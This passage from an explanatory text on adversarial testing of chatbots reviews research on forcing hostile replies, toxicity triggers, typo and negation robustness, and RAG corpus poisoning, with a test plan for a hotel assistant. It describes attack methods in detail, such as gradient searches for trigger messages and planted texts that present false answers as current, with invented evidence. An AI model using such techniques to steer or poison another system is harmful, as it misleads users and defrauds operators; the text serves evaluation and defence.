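The same criterion affects the evidence on whether such messages transfer from one model to another. On conversations about emotional experiences, messages made for the other two models succeeded against BART in 64% and 67% of cases, while random choice with access to BART itself succeeded in 52%. The messages did transfer, but the gain over random choice is modest. An operator can also limit the effect of this attack by capping the length of replies, though a reply cut off mid-sentence may be useless to the customer.

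### Searching for a message that produces a chosen reply

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, asked whether any message, even one unlike a real message, could make a well-trained chatbot insult or threaten its user. They trained seq2seq models on the Ubuntu conversations, the Switchboard collection of recorded telephone conversations, and film subtitles. People are mostly friendly in the first two collections, while the subtitles contain plenty of abuse.

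For each collection they drew up a list of 1,000 hostile replies, and their program searched for a message that would produce each one. It had full access to the model and worked as follows:

1. Start with a random message of up to 15 words.
2. Take one word position and use the gradient to shortlist 100 words that might make the target reply more probable there.
3. Try all 100 in the model and keep the best one if it improves on the current word.
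4. Move to the next position, and go through the whole message again until a full pass brings no improvement or the program has made 50 passes.
5. Repeat from ten random starting points and keep the best message.

The search can take up to 750,000 trials per target (15 positions × 100 words × 50 passes × 10 starts). Trying every message would take far more, since even a 10,000-word vocabulary allows 10⁶⁰ messages of 15 words.

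A search can fail even when a solution exists. He and Glass therefore also ran theirs on a list of *normal* replies that the model had already produced for other messages, so they knew each reply had a solution. A third list held *random* strings of common words.

They counted hits in several ways. With greedy decoding, the model had to output the target exactly. For sampling, they didn't draw any replies, but looked at the probability the model gave the target. The bar was the average log-probability per word that the same model gave to people's real replies in the test data. In the looser version, the target's average had to clear the bar, and in the stricter version, every single word had to. These are the results for the models with attention:

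| Training conversations | Normal replies found | Hostile, greedy decoding | Hostile, average clears the bar | Hostile, every word clears the bar | Hostile, every word clears the bar and the message is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 82.8% | 0% | 57.7% | 16.7% | 10.2% |
| Switchboard | 100% | 0% | 20.8% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Film subtitles | 100% | 6.6% | 73.5% | 29.4% | 9.8% |

For the Ubuntu model, He and Glass required the normal replies to appear under greedy decoding. The other two models gave too few different replies that way, so He and Glass used the every-word test for them. A message was "plausible" if a separate language model assigned it about the same probability as ordinary sentences from the conversations. None of the random strings produced a hit under any definition.

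The results depend heavily on the decoding method. With greedy decoding, the two models with friendly training data never produced a hostile target reply, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review of the field, concludes that the search "hardly succeeds" on hand-written malicious replies. That conclusion fits the greedy results but leaves out the sampling results. The failures under greedy decoding also don't prove that no message could force a hostile reply, because on Ubuntu the search missed 17% of the replies it should have been able to find.

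A hit in the sampling test means that the model gave the threat at least as high a probability per word as a typical human reply. It doesn't show how often a user would see a threat. For the Ubuntu model, the bar was a probability of about 0.02 per word. A four-word threat that only just cleared it, with the end marker as a fifth word, would have a probability of 0.02⁵, or about one in 300 million. Any one sensible reply of that length is about as rare, because people can phrase a reply in so many ways. To estimate how often users would see hostile replies, a tester would have to draw many replies to the same message and count all the hostile ones, whatever their wording.

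A model trained on friendly conversations can still give threats an appreciable probability. To explain this on Ubuntu, He and Glass point to the word "kill", which is common in technical chat because users "kill" frozen programs. The model could combine it with other familiar words into a threat nobody had made. More than 70% of the hostile Ubuntu targets that passed the strictest test appeared nowhere in the training conversations, not even inside a longer sentence, so removing abuse from the training data would not have removed these replies. He and Glass concluded that ordinary training teaches a model what to say but not what to avoid. *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019) then proposed the first remedy.

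### Searching without access to the model

The attacker in that experiment had the model's parameters. In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) attacked a public chatbot using only its replies. The chatbot was a seq2seq model trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. They trained a second seq2seq model that takes the reply the attacker wants and generates a message that might lead to it.

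To train this *reverse dialogue generator*, they sent 160,000 Twitter posts to the chatbot and recorded its replies. They then trained the generator to reconstruct each post from the reply. Next, they used reinforcement learning. The generator wrote a message for a target reply, and the chatbot answered it. The reward was the similarity between that answer and the target, or zero if the similarity was under 0.5. This training made the generator more likely to write messages that received high rewards.

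In the final test, the targets included real tweets, grouped by length. The generator wrote up to 200 candidate messages for each target, and the researchers sent them all to the chatbot and kept the one whose reply was most similar to the target. For comparison, they also sent the message that had prompted the real tweet.

A year later, Liu, Derr and colleagues (2020), in *Chat as Expected*, dropped the reusable generator and ran a separate search for each target. The new method also used reinforcement learning, but it estimated a reward after every word of the message by completing the message in several ways and sending the results to the chatbot. The average similarity to the real targets was as follows:

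| Message sent to the chatbot | Targets of 1–3 words | 4–6 words | 7–10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original message | 0.439 | 0.518 | 0.566 |
| 2019 generator before reinforcement learning, one try | 0.446 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| 2019 generator after reinforcement learning, one try | 0.486 | 0.560 | 0.588 |
| 2019 generator, best of 50 | 0.599 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| 2019 generator, best of 200 | 0.621 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
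| 2020 search for each target | 0.69 | 0.726 | 0.748 |

For the shortest targets, the 2019 method raised similarity from 0.439 to 0.621. Only about a quarter of that rise came from the training, and the rest came from allowing up to 200 tries, compared with one for the original message. Two hundred ordinary tweets might also have done fairly well, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much the reverse generator contributed.

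The later search did better but needed far more queries. With Liu and colleagues' settings, one target could take about 12,500 messages (5 messages per round, up to 10 words each, 5 completions per word, 50 rounds). A company could slow both methods by limiting how many messages an account can send. The 2019 generator also needed its 160,000 exchanges before the attack could begin.

The 2020 experiments included an easier goal, a reply that contains one chosen word. The search succeeded for 65% of common words. It succeeded for 30% of 50 offensive words, even with twice as many rounds and twice as many messages per round. The reward in this experiment uses the probability that the chatbot gives the chosen word at each position, although Liu and colleagues describe their attacker as black-box. This version of the attack would need changes to work on the text-only hotel assistant.

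### What counts as a forced reply

Every figure in the similarity table depends on one method of comparing sentences. The method averages the embeddings of the words in each sentence, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages (*cosine similarity*). A value of 1 means the averages point in the same direction. The method ignores word order, so "The hotel owes the guest" and "the guest owes the hotel" have a similarity of exactly 1.

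The method is also nearly blind to the word "not". Suppose that the embeddings of the words in "your deposit is safe" add up to (3, 2), and that "not" has the embedding (0, 1). "Your deposit is not safe" then adds up to (3, 3). Averaging doesn't affect the angle, so the similarity is

(3 × 3 + 2 × 3) / (√13 × √18) ≈ 0.98

Something similar happened in the 2019 experiment, where the target was "i'm just trying to be a good person". The chatbot's reply began "i'm not" and went on to say that it was trying to be a better person. Liu and colleagues count this pair as a success, with a similarity of 0.952. Other successes were real, including one reply that matched its target word for word.

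Niu and Bansal used the same kind of score to compare messages before and after their edits. The similarity to the originals was 0.96 for negated messages and 0.70 for paraphrased ones. By this measure, paraphrasing a message changes it much more than negating it does.

Another warning sign is that similarity rose with the length of the target, even though a longer sentence should be harder to force. It also rose for the original messages, which were not designed to force anything. The most likely explanation is that longer sentences share more common words, which make any two averages more similar.

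A trained scorer is not automatically safer. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (2019) describes an attack on ADEM, a neural network that rates chatbot replies. A brute-force search using a database of 470,000 Twitter replies found replies that raised the average rating from 2.75 to 3.93. If an attack program optimises a score, some of its apparent successes will come from flaws in the score, so the final judgement should come from people or from a scorer that the search never used.

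A stricter test should define success by the attacker's goal. If the goal is to give hotel guests a fraudster's bank details, the test should count only exact matches, because a single wrong digit ruins the fraud but hardly affects the similarity. If the goal is a false statement, a person who doesn't know how the reply was produced should judge whether it makes the same claim as the target without retracting it elsewhere, a test the reply about being a good person would fail.

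When a chatbot samples its replies, the best result out of 200 may be due to chance. The tester should send the message that produced it again, say 100 times under the chatbot's normal settings, and report how often the chatbot gives the forced reply. The tester should also give ordinary messages the same number of tries and have the same judges assess the replies.

### Drawing abuse from an ordinary-looking message

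An attacker who wants to embarrass a company can do it with almost any insult from its chatbot, so the attack doesn't have to produce one exact sentence. Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, began by measuring how often chatbots give toxic replies without an attack. They sent two public chatbots comments from the politics board of the web forum 4chan and from four sections of Reddit. They scored every message and reply with Google's Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

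With the 4chan comments, about 7% of the non-toxic messages sent to a small model called BlenderBot drew a toxic reply, compared with 11% of the toxic ones. Non-toxic messages still accounted for more of the toxic replies, because there were far more of them. Of all exchanges, 5.21% paired a non-toxic message with a toxic reply, while 3.17% paired a toxic message with one. With the Reddit comments, non-toxic messages that drew toxic replies made up between 0.45% and 1.46% of exchanges.

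Many of the messages that caused trouble were questions, often about race or politics, but others were entirely bland. For example, when asked what some people had been talking about, BlenderBot replied that they had been talking about how the user was a bad person.

Si and colleagues then collected the non-toxic 4chan messages that had drawn toxic replies and trained GPT-2 to write similar ones, a system they call ToxicBuddy. They generated 3,000 new messages with each version. On TwitterBot, the other chatbot they measured, the share of exchanges with a non-toxic message and a toxic reply rose from 2.68% with the original comments to 23.47% with the generated messages. On the small BlenderBot, it fell from 5.21% to 2.70%. They also sent the messages developed on TwitterBot to three chatbots that were not used in the training, and the rates were 3.27%, 6.67% and 8.27%.

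As a benchmark, Si and colleagues used messages that people had written to provoke chatbots. These scored only 1.7% to 3.5% on the same three chatbots, but the comparison is unfair because the measure doesn't count toxic replies to toxic messages, and many of the human-written provocations were toxic. Si and colleagues also ran a separate classifier on every reply, regardless of the message. It flagged 2.9% to 5.8% of the replies to ToxicBuddy, still roughly two or three times the 1.3% to 3.1% it flagged for the human-written provocations.

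The choice of scorer can affect the result more than the choice of attack. For DialoGPT, one of the three unseen chatbots, Perspective gave a rate of 8.27% and the classifier flagged 3.70% of replies. A list of offensive words and phrases matched no replies, so a tester who relied on it would have passed the chatbot.

ToxicBuddy generated single messages outside any conversation. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) instead placed the attack within a conversation. They used DialoGPT to generate 100 ten-turn conversations, half on neutral subjects and half on more sensitive ones, with the attacker's message on the third turn.

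Earlier attacks of this type used strings of unrelated words, which a simple check for strange text would catch. Mehrabi and colleagues had DialoGPT write complete sentences that fitted the conversation, then chose among the candidates. Their messages had a perplexity of about 160, measured with GPT-2, compared with about 39 for unaltered conversation and about ten million for the earlier word strings. Human raters found a toxic reply in around 20% of the conversations, which is comparable to the rate for the word strings.

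The researchers' scoring was more careful than most. In one check, the attacker used one toxicity detector to choose its messages, and two others scored the chatbot's replies. The attack was about as effective as before, so it wasn't merely exploiting one detector's quirks.

"Imperceptible" in the title refers to fluency, not politeness. The attack worked best when it chose the most toxic candidate sentence each time, and worst when it chose the least toxic, which was closest to an ordinary message. It is much easier to provoke a chatbot with fluent abuse than with a fluent, inoffensive message.

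Neither set of messages looks much like what a hotel receives. The hotel's testers could start from real guest messages, with the names removed, and send them at different points in longer conversations. Complaints would be sensible to test first, because an irritated guest can be rude without intending an attack, and the assistant should stay polite either way.

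## Testing whether a reworded message gets the wrong stored reply

An attacker who can send messages but can't add or change stored replies can't make a selector return a new insult or a false phone number, but may still get an approved reply meant for a different question. For example, if the hotel assistant's 5,000 stored replies include "Your refund is on its way", a guest who gets that reply to a question about towels could use a screenshot of it in a later dispute. The attacker may also prefer to reach the generator, which takes over when no stored reply scores high enough, by looking for wording that matches nothing in the store.

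Ordinary guests run into the same failures when they make a typo or ask a question in an unusual way, so these tests are worth running even on a chatbot that nobody wants to attack.

### Why selectors reward shared words

Selectors are usually trained with wrong replies taken from other conversations, so the model can reject most of them by checking whether the message and the reply share words or a topic. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021) argue in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation* that selectors rely too heavily on this shortcut. The shortcut works badly in a real system, where most of the leading candidates are on the right topic. For example, a guest might ask "Can I cancel my booking without paying?" The stored reply "You can pay for your booking by card" shares several words with the question, while the correct reply, "There is no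 charge until 6 p.m. the day before", shares none.

Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) show in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* that a model can accept a reply for its choice of words even when the reply makes no sense. They trained a model, DEB, on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges to judge whether a reply is a valid next line. They meant it to grade chatbots, but it processes the conversation and the reply together, as a cross-encoder selector does. DEB accepted 87.9% of valid replies. It still accepted 60.0% when the researchers reversed the word order, which turns a reply into nonsense, and 60.1% when they deleted everything except the nouns.

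Small edits to the message cause trouble in a different way, by moving its embedding. In the earlier laptop example, the reply about the power button beat the one about returns. Suppose a typing mistake moves the message's embedding from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.5, 0.87):

- Power button: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.87 × 0.4 ≈ 0.80
- Returns: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.87 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93

The customer now gets the returns policy.

### Changing one letter

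Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems*, tested such edits on two chatbots that picked their replies from Reddit comments, one for films and one for politics. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) describe the film version in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*. It found the stored conversations most similar to the current one, took 20 replies from them, and returned the reply with the highest probability under VHRED, the generator that Niu and Bansal later tested. The comparison used one embedding per whole word, so a misspelt word probably had no embedding and would have been left out.

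The researchers started with 20 sentences per chatbot. For each sentence they made 1,000 versions with a single character added, removed or replaced, and six paraphrases. They then measured the cosine similarity of the edited messages to the originals, and of the new replies to the original replies:

| Chatbot | Edit | Similarity of messages | Similarity of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | One character | 0.93 | 0.67 |
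| Films | Paraphrase | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Politics | One character | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Politics | Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In one case, a user wrote "Inside Out is really funny", and the chatbot agreed that the film was hilarious. When the title was misspelled as "Insde Out", the chatbot replied that it hadn't really found the film funny.

These averages don't measure how many replies changed. If an unchanged reply scores 1 and two unrelated film comments score 0.5, an average of 0.67 would mean that about two thirds of the replies changed. If unrelated comments score 0.3, the same average would mean that slightly under half changed. A changed reply also isn't always wrong. When asked a paraphrased question about *Mad Max*, the chatbot called the film one of its favourites instead of "okay", and both are fair answers. All 20,000 misspelt messages for each chatbot came from the same 20 sentences,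 so the sample is also smaller than it looks.

Still, the experiment shows that a trivial typing mistake can reverse a chatbot's stated opinion. A tester can improve on the experiment by counting how many replies change and having people judge them.

### Near-miss replies

A selector may look reliable in tests with edited messages simply because no wrong reply in its store is similar enough to the right one to compete with it. Sai and colleagues therefore built DailyDialog++, a collection that contains wrong replies designed to be mistaken for right ones. Annotators read a short everyday conversation, picked words from it, and wrote an unsuitable reply that used those words or related ones. Other annotators checked the results.

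In one conversation, a speaker claims to do 30 push-ups a minute and the other doubts it. "Start your timer, here we go" is a valid reply, although it shares no words with the conversation. "Push up the window and look out for a minute" shares several but makes no sense as a reply. The collection has five wrong replies like this, called "hard" or "adversarial" negatives, for each of 11,429 conversations.

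Writing near misses by hand is slow, so later papers automated it. Gupta and colleagues used two methods. In one, they blanked out parts of a related line and had a language model fill the gaps as if for a different conversation. In the other, the model wrote a reply to a different conversation using keywords from the real one. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *PNEG*, gave GPT-3 some of the human-written near misses as examples and had it write more. All three papers tested on DailyDialog++, before and after adding near misses to the training:

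| Model and measure | Near misses in training written by | Random wrong replies, before → after | Near misses, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEB, accuracy (Sai and colleagues) | People | 88.3% → 88.7% | 66.8% → 92.7% |
| BERT, accuracy (Gupta and colleagues) | Gap-filling program | 89.3% → 88.3% | 77.8% → 87.5% |
| Poly-encoder, recall@1 of 6 (Gupta and colleagues) | Keyword program | 84.9% → 82.8% | 68.4% → 78.8% |
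| BERT, recall@1 of 6 (Lee and colleagues) | GPT-3 | 86.5% → 86.7% | 67.4% → 93.7% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy and about 17% recall@1. Before training on near misses, every model did much worse on them than on random replies. That training closed much or all of the gap with little downside. Operators don't need many hand-written examples. With only nine example conversations, Lee and colleagues reached 93.8% on near misses, although recall on random replies was about three points lower than with the full set. Gupta and colleagues also tried a low-effort alternative, using existing replies that share words with the conversation as the wrong examples. This raised BERT's accuracy on near misses from 77.8% to 84.4%.

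The gains probably overstate the benefit in practice. The near misses in the test came from the same annotation project as the training data or, for GPT-3, the examples, so a model may have learned the annotators' habits. For instance, the near misses average 13.8 words and the valid replies 10.1, so a model could do fairly well by rejecting long replies. Another of Sai and colleagues' models, trained only on near misses, reached 87.7% on near misses but only 60.5% on random replies, which should have been easier.

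Lee and colleagues found a clearer trade-off on PersonaChat, a collection of small talk between people playing characters. Their near miss there was a line copied from the conversation, and this single candidate cut recall@1 from 81.5% to 31.6%. Training with near misses generated by GPT-3 raised it to 68.4% but lowered recall on random replies to 77.4%.

DailyDialog++ is still in use. *DRE* (2025) combines it with two other collections, for which GPT-4 wrote the near misses.

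### How current models handle typos, paraphrases and "not"

Typing mistakes affect many newer embedding models less than older ones. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) measures how edits to web search queries of about six words lower nDCG@10, a score that rewards placing relevant passages near the top of the first ten results. One misspelt word lowered the score by about 42% for Contriever, a 2022 model, and by 17% for BGE-M3, from 2024. The score fell by 6% to 12% for three general-purpose models built on large language models (Qwen3, Linq and GTE). It fell by about 27% for two others that developers had trained for reasoning, so building on a large language model doesn't guarantee tolerance of typos.

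Different wording still reduced performance for all of them. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced it by 22% to 27%, and paraphrasing the query reduced it by 13% to 20%. Some of the synonyms were poor (the program turned "come out" into "arriving out"), so the editing program caused part of the drop. Length also mattered, since paraphrasing questions of about 18 words reduced performance by only about 3%. Many chat messages are short, so the larger drops may be closer to what a helpdesk would see.

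In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) checked their rewrites more carefully. A language model rewrote the test texts, and people rated a sample on how well the rewrites carried out the task and kept the meaning. The average rating was 4.1 out of 5. Across 11 embedding models and 19 English test sets, scores fell by an average of 8.4 points, or 4.6 excluding translations into other languages. Larger models scored higher overall, but in most cases their scores were still around five points lower on rewritten texts than on the originals, so an operator can't count on a bigger embedding model to solve the problem.

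Negation is harder still. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of passages that differ only in a negation, such as descriptions of a locked box and an unlocked one. Each pair has two questions, one for each passage, and a model passes only if it ranks the right passage first for both. Random guessing would pass 25% of pairs. A model that ignores the negation passes almost none, because it ranks the same passage first for both questions.

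| Type of model | Model | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| Dual encoder | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| Dual encoder | GritLM-7B, the best of this type | 39.0% |
| Cross-encoder | bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 43.5% |
| Cross-encoder | jina-reranker-v2, the best of this type | 65.2% |
| Language model asked to rank | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
| Language model asked to rank | o3-mini | 77.3% |

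This is a good reason to add a re-ranker, but the re-ranker has to work on the lists that a real search returns. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same questions to search about 2,000 passages. A search that combined embeddings with word matching ordered only 10.8% of the pairs correctly for both questions. Re-ranking its top 20 results raised this to 43.4% with bge-reranker-v2-m3 and to 59.0% with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model.

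A ranker trained only on the pairs placed the right passage above the other one in its pair for 56.6% of questions, compared with 52.3% for the plain search. But the right passage's average position fell from 4th to 92nd. A test of a chatbot that returns one reply would miss this drop if it compared only the two paired passages.

Some systems also decide whether to use the store at all. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, studied systems in which the language model chooses whether to search. Rewording a question without changing its meaning flipped the decision in up to 55% of cases. Similarly, a rewording that lowers the best stored reply's score could result in a hotel guest receiving generated text instead of approved text.

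### Running the test on the hotel assistant

The hotel's testers could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 200 real guest messages, remove the names, and have reception staff mark every stored reply that would suit each one. Marking only one would turn harmless changes into errors.
2. Write 20 harmless edits of each message, including typing mistakes, synonyms and paraphrases. Someone who hasn't seen the assistant's replies should confirm that the meaning is the same.
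3. Write one edit of each message that changes which replies are suitable, for example by adding "not" or changing a date, and mark the suitable replies again.
4. Find near misses in the repository, such as the summer pool hours for a question about winter. Where there are none, write some and add them to a private copy of the store.
5. Run every message and record the reply, its score, whether the generator took over, and the position of the best suitable reply.

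A selector normally picks the same reply each time it gets the same message, so one run per message is enough unless the chatbot generates the reply instead. Testers should also report how often the unedited messages get unsuitable replies, since the edits didn't cause those errors.

Suppose that all 200 original messages get suitable stored replies, and that the 4,000 harmless edits give these invented results:

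| Result | Edited messages | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same reply | 3,520 | Pass |
| Different but suitable stored reply | 280 | Harmless change |
| Unsuitable stored reply | 80 | Harmful change |
| Generator takes over | 120 | Staff must judge the generated reply |

The top choice changed in 480 cases, or 12%, but the selector returned a wrong reply in only 80, or 2%. If the edits resemble what guests type, 2% is a reasonable estimate of the error rate for accidental typing mistakes. An attacker, however, can try many versions and needs only one that works. The testers should therefore also report the share of original messages with at least one harmful edit. Here that share could be anywhere from 2%, if four messages fail on every edit, to 40%, if 80 messages fail once each.

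For edits that change the meaning, testers can use the paired scoring from the negation tests and pass a pair only if both the original and the edited message get suitable replies. Otherwise, a selector that ignores "not" would still get half the marks. Testers should also record the direction of each error, because giving a guest with a nut allergy the reply meant for guests without one could be dangerous, while the opposite mistake only wastes someone's time.

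Testing with near misses requires measuring how often a suitable reply outranks them and how often it comes first in the whole store. If the chatbot scores well on the first measure and badly on the second, the developers have probably repeated the mistake behind the ranker that put the right passage 92nd.

After any change to the selector, the testers should rerun the same messages and count corrections and new errors separately. In Bian and colleagues' test, bge-reranker-v2-m3 corrected 788 of the plain search's errors but introduced 310 new ones, while Qwen3-14B corrected 753 and introduced only 65. Training on negation can also make ordinary search worse. When van den Elsen and colleagues chose the version of one re-ranker that did best on negation, it passed 71.3% of pairs but scored only 0.16 on ordinary web queries (a score of 1 means the right passage always comes first). The version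 they chose using both tests passed 71.6% and scored 0.30. For the hotel, one new error about a fire alarm could matter more than a dozen corrections about towels, so staff should read each new error.

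## Testing what a planted reply, document or memory can do

An attacker who can add text to a chatbot's store, such as the hotel's translator who added the false bank details, doesn't have to message the chatbot. The attack takes effect when somebody else asks an ordinary question.

For a planted entry to work, the search must return it (the *retrieval condition*). If a generator writes the final reply, the entry must also make the generator give the attacker's answer (the *steering condition*). *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls this second condition the generation condition.

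In a plain repository, retrieval is enough, because the chatbot sends the winning reply as it stands. In the earlier laptop example, the message had the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the honest reply about the power button scored 0.96. Suppose an attacker adds a reply with the same embedding as the message:

- Planted reply: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00

The chatbot selects the planted reply, and the customer gets whatever phone number or instruction it contains. A minimum score wouldn't help, because the planted reply scores higher than the legitimate one and so passes any threshold the legitimate one passes.

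The retrieval condition is stricter in a repository, though, because the planted reply has to rank first. A RAG system often passes about five passages to the generator, so a planted passage may only need to rank fifth. But the generator then also receives genuine passages that may contradict the planted one.

### One passage for many questions

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, studied only retrieval, asking how few passages an attacker must add before the search starts returning them for questions the attacker has never seen.

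Their program used the retriever's gradients to replace tokens in a real passage one at a time, to raise the passage's average score over a set of sample questions. This average equals the passage's score against the average of the questions' embeddings, so one passage can score well with a whole group of similar questions. For example, if two questions have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), a passage at their average, (0.7, 0.7), scores 0.98 with both, which would still be higher than the honest laptop reply's score. To cover more varied questions, the researchers grouped them and made one passage for each group.

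They added the passages to a store of about 2.6 million from Wikipedia and tested five dual encoders with new questions from Natural Questions, the collection of search queries that Lewis and colleagues also used. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results:

| Retriever | 1 planted passage | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
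| Contriever, trained further on web searches | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
| DPR, trained on several collections | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the store, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for every retriever in the table. But success rates varied widely between retrievers, and the most vulnerable one was the only one not trained on pairs of questions and correct passages.

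A place in the top 20 is also much easier to get than first place. In one test, Zhong and colleagues began each passage with a conspiracy theory and optimised only the rest. Ten such passages reached the top 20 for 59.6% of questions, and they conclude that users would see the message after two or three queries. That is true only of users who look through all 20 results. For a chatbot that returns a single reply, a tester has to count how often planted text ranks first.

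The attacker must also have the retriever's parameters and, as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) points out, a full training set of questions. Passages made for one retriever worked on a similar one for fewer than 0.5% of questions, and never worked on a different type of retriever or on BM25, a standard word-matching method.

The passages did carry over to other subjects. Fifty passages made with Natural Questions appeared for 94.1% of the questions put to a store of financial texts. The hotel uses a public selector unchanged, so an attacker could prepare entries for it without seeing any guest's messages.

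Passages like these are mostly gibberish, so a generator is unlikely to follow them. When Zou and colleagues used the same method against a RAG system, 99% of the texts the generator received were planted, but it gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions. A chatbot that selects replies from a repository would send the gibberish itself to the guest. That reply would be useless, but it may be enough for an attacker who only wants to vandalize the chatbot.

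### Five planted texts for each question

PoisonedRAG, first released in 2024 and published by 2025, meets both conditions but targets one known question at a time. Zou and colleagues picked 100 factual questions from each of three collections. For each question, they used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer and five short texts supporting it. In the black-box version, each planted text began with the question itself, so that the search would find it, and then made the false claim. The attacker could not read the store or query the retriever or generator.

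The system retrieved five texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, it gave the attacker's answer to 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches. The stores held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts, respectively. The results with GPT-4 were similar, at 97%, 93% and 92%.

Zou and colleagues also tested the two halves of the planted text separately. These are the results on Natural Questions:

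| What the planted texts contained | Share of retrieved texts that were planted | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| The false claim only | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

The false claim did fairly well alone because it was about the same subject as the question, so the search often found it. On HotpotQA, with the false claim alone, the search returned 99% of the planted texts and the attack succeeded every time. An attacker who writes a clear, relevant falsehood may meet both conditions without any special technique.

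The headline figures depend on the number of planted texts, however. With five planted texts and five places to fill, the generator saw almost nothing else. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved texts were planted:

| Planted texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
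| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When only one of the five texts was planted, it still determined about half of the answers. For most systems this figure is more useful than the 97%, because an attacker can rarely count on planting every text.

A larger store gave little protection, because a planted text competes only with the few others that deal with the same question. Five planted texts make up about 0.0002% of a store of 2.7 million. In a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. Rewording the question lowered the success rate to between 79% and 93%. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five lowered it further, but it was still 41% on HotpotQA.

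The attack also worked less well against an agent that wrote its own search queries, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three collections. This is probably because the agent's queries no longer matched the question in the planted texts.

Zou and colleagues counted any reply that contained the attacker's answer as a success, so some of the successes were not real. One reply said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then named the real composer. When people judged GPT-4's replies on Natural Questions, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%. The drop was small partly because the questions had short factual answers. They left out open-ended questions, which are much harder to score.

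The planted texts hardly affected unrelated questions. The search returned a planted text for 0.3% of 1,000 such questions, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checks a chatbot with a general set of questions would therefore see no drop in quality, even while the attack worked perfectly on its target.

Xu and colleagues list several later attacks that instead make the generator refuse to answer. They also describe UniC-RAG, which groups varied questions as Zhong and colleagues did, but optimises a few texts both to be retrieved and to steer the answer. Attackers may therefore face less of a trade-off between affecting many questions and controlling the answers than the two older papers suggest.

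### A single planted text

Several newer attacks plant a single text per question, because five texts that push the same false answer are easier to notice than one, and because many insiders have only one chance to add something. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that looks for this kind of repetition.

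*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which presents the right answer as outdated and the false one as current. AuthChain, also from 2025, adds invented evidence and an appeal to authority. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combined these ideas in a short story. The planted text says that the accepted answer used to be right, invents events that changed it, and names institutions that supposedly agree.

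Lu and colleagues compared the methods with one planted text per question, on 100 questions from each collection. The ranges cover four generators:

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, cut to one text | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 47–58% | 39–49% | 28–45% |
| CorruptRAG, reworded by a language model | 73–77% | 55–63% | 58–62% |
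| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

The argument in a planted text seems to matter a great deal. PoisonedRAG's texts usually ranked higher in the search, but they changed far fewer answers. A tester who plants only a bare false statement could underestimate the effect of a better-argued text.

The stores in this experiment were small, however. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 honest passages and then added the 100 planted texts, so nearly half of the store was planted, with little more than one honest passage per question to contradict the planted one. Planted texts made up a third of the HotpotQA store and about 1% of the MS MARCO store, which held 9,139 honest passages. ToxicRAG did worst on MS MARCO.

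In tests on HotpotQA stores of up to 100,000 passages, ToxicRAG's success reportedly varied less with store size than that of the simple CorruptRAG template. But the extra passages were chosen at random, so few would have been about the question. Ten genuine documents on the same subject as the question would be a harder test than 100,000 on other subjects.

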